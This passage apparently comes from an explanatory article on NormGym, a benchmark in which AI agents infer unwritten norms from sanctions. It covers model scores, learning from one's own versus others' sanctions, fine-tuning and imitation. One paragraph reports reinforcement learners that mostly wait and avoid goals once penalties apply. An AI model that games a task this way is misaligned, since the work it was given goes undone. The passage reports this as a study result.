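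The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. After each one it writes down its best guess and how confident it is. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are sanctions to observe. The newcomer then takes its final guess into new episodes, which the researchers arranged so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. It succeeds only if it reaches both goals without a single violation, which Li and colleagues call joint success:

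| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88.0% |

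Four smaller models scored between 0% and 3.3%. The scores in the table are for the layout where the newcomer had learned the norm. Claude Opus 5 still scored 51.3% in an unfamiliar layout, such as a library or a bank, so what it had learned mostly carried over. Nobody seems to have published NormGym results for newer models yet.

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in nine episodes out of ten when the researchers told it the norm, so it can generally follow these norms once it knows them. Its score fell by almost 47 points when it had to work them out for itself, which suggests that its main difficulty is learning them.

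For the human figure of 88.0%, Li and colleagues took the best result on each norm, not the average. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. The test was meant to check that people could solve the tasks, and it doesn't show that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

The researchers also trained reinforcement learners from scratch, with a million steps of practice for each norm. These learners achieved joint success in 8.0% or 12.7% of episodes, depending on the type of neural network. They learned to reach nearly all their goals in the familiar café when violations and collisions carried no penalties, but with penalties they reached few goals and spent more than half of their steps waiting. In about a fifth of the test episodes they did nothing but wait, which would be enough for an agent whose only aim was to avoid penalties.

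### Whose mistakes do the models learn from?

Li and colleagues tracked what the models were learning by having GPT-5.6 Sol score every written guess from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the real norm. Thirty people reviewed a sample of the scores and agreed with about 70% of them. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions.

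The guesses improved most after the model's own violations, less after violations by others, and hardly at all after others complied. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed at step 40 that it must keep more than six squares away from agents in other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without being sanctioned. The model kept the rule until step 96, when it received a sanction itself.

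This is an inefficient way to learn. A library robot that learned this way could watch the librarian scold ten callers and still not understand until it was scolded itself. Most of the human participants said they relied either on watching others or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

However, NormGym makes a model's own violations easier to remember than other agents' violations. The model's memory includes a written record of any sanction it received in the last ten steps, and of up to five older cases. Other agents' sanctions appear only as a red cross in the current picture. Once the picture changes, the model has no record of the cross unless it mentioned it in its reasoning, which it can reread for ten steps. The models may therefore have difficulty learning from others, or they may have lost the evidence. Recording everyone's sanctions in the same way would help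 distinguish these explanations.

Memory is less likely to explain the 173 moves, because the model could see many of them as they happened, and any one of them should have been enough to reject the rule.

### Does training help?

Li and colleagues tried to improve a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower task. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept the other 17 for testing. The second column below shows accuracy on the training task itself, using norms the model had not trained on, and the third shows joint success in the full test:

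| Training task | Accuracy before and after | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0% |
| Picking the norm from a list | 17% → 47% | 3.9% |
| Choosing a good action that follows the norm | 26% → 56% | 2.0% |
| Judging whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53% → 80% | 0% |
| Choosing actions and judging moves | 40% → 70% | 13.7% |

The model clearly learned each task, but little of this carried over to the full test. An agent that can identify whether a given move breaks a norm must still find the right evidence over 200 steps, settle on a rule and act on it. The best result, a 13.7% success rate, is also uncertain because it represents seven successes in only 51 episodes, three for each of the 17 norms. After training, the model's guesses still hardly changed in response to other agents' behaviour. A larger model might gain more, but the researchers tested only this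 one.

### Do language models copy habits or not?

The two projects' findings on imitation seem to conflict. To test for imitation in NormGym, Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the background agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms. It never named the habit as the norm, which suggests that it was not just imitating the others.

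But the tests differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | *Reading the Room* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A small newcomer with its drafts edited by GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Task | Writing answers | Moving around a grid |
| Sanctions the newcomer can see | Refusals to answer its own messages | Red crosses on any agent, including itself |
| Who has the unenforced habit | Individual agents | All the background agents |
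| Norms in the imitation test | Not limited to norms the newcomer had mastered | Eight that the model had already solved perfectly |

The choice of norms could explain much of the difference. A model that solves a norm every time has probably found strong evidence for it, so an irrelevant habit is less likely to mislead it. The test leaves out the norms that GPT-5.6 Sol found hard, where it would have had more reason to fall back on imitation. The sanctions may also matter, because the established agents in the debates always comply, so the newcomer never sees one of them penalised for leaving something out.

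Measuring joint success can also miss copying. An agent that pauses after every move for no reason takes longer but can still reach both goals without breaking the norm. But a chatbot that opens with a sonnet may run out of words before it answers the question.

NormGym's other results look more like those of *Reading the Room*. On the two norms where GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, both of which forbade using a door, the habit seems to have misled it at least once, when it took the other agents' pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way. Li and colleagues also split the models' final guesses about all 50 norms into separate rules. For Claude Opus 5, the most successful model, 43% of these rules were neither part of the norm nor implied by it. It once described correctly how to queue, then added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. These invented rules may not be copied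 habits, but they show that even a successful model can misunderstand what the community requires.

### Sanctions without motives or excuses

Both tests make sanctions much easier to interpret than they are in life. Li and colleagues define the sanction on an agent as:

ω = 1 − w

Here w is 1 if the agent's move is permissible under the true norm and 0 otherwise, so the sanction ω is 1 whenever an agent breaks the norm and 0 whenever it doesn't. Similarly, in the debate community, the established agents refuse to answer exactly when the newcomer's last message broke the norm.

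Suppose the library worked like this. The robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that phone calls are banned, and librarians scold every caller if there is a ban and none if there isn't. After one scolding, the probability of a ban becomes:

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0) = 1

One call without a scolding would lower the probability to 0. With the more realistic figures used earlier, the same two events changed it to 0.75 and 0.10. This is why a single unpunished move should have refuted GPT-5.6 Sol's rule about keeping its distance. A perfect reasoner with a list of NormGym's 50 norms could in principle find the right one after as few as six yes-or-no observations, because six answers can distinguish 2⁶ = 64 possibilities. The models had no such list, but they had 200 steps.

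NormGym has one event that resembles an excuse. Agents can push each other, and an agent pushed into a forbidden area receives no sanction. This exemption follows a fixed rule, and the model's instructions explain how pushing works, so the newcomer never has to decide whether to believe someone's claim of an emergency.

Neither test includes mistaken, late or hostile sanctions, or evaluators who excuse their friends. A learner could score 100% on both without understanding why people punish each other. Models that struggle when every sanction is accurate should do even worse when some are not. Li and colleagues list noisy feedback and changing norms among the things missing from their test.

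Real communities may be easier in other ways, because most of their norms resemble ones a language model has read about, many have a purpose it could guess, and it can ask people what the rules are. A score of 55.3% on arbitrary norms therefore doesn't predict how often Claude Opus 5 would follow the norms of a real community such as a library.

A model's prior knowledge can also interfere with learning a local norm. A robot that has read many descriptions of silent libraries might keep hushing visitors in a library where the librarians don't mind people talking. To behave properly there, it would have to give more weight to the librarians' lack of objection than to everything it had read. Tests that use arbitrary norms can't reveal this problem, because the model has no expectations about those norms to overcome.
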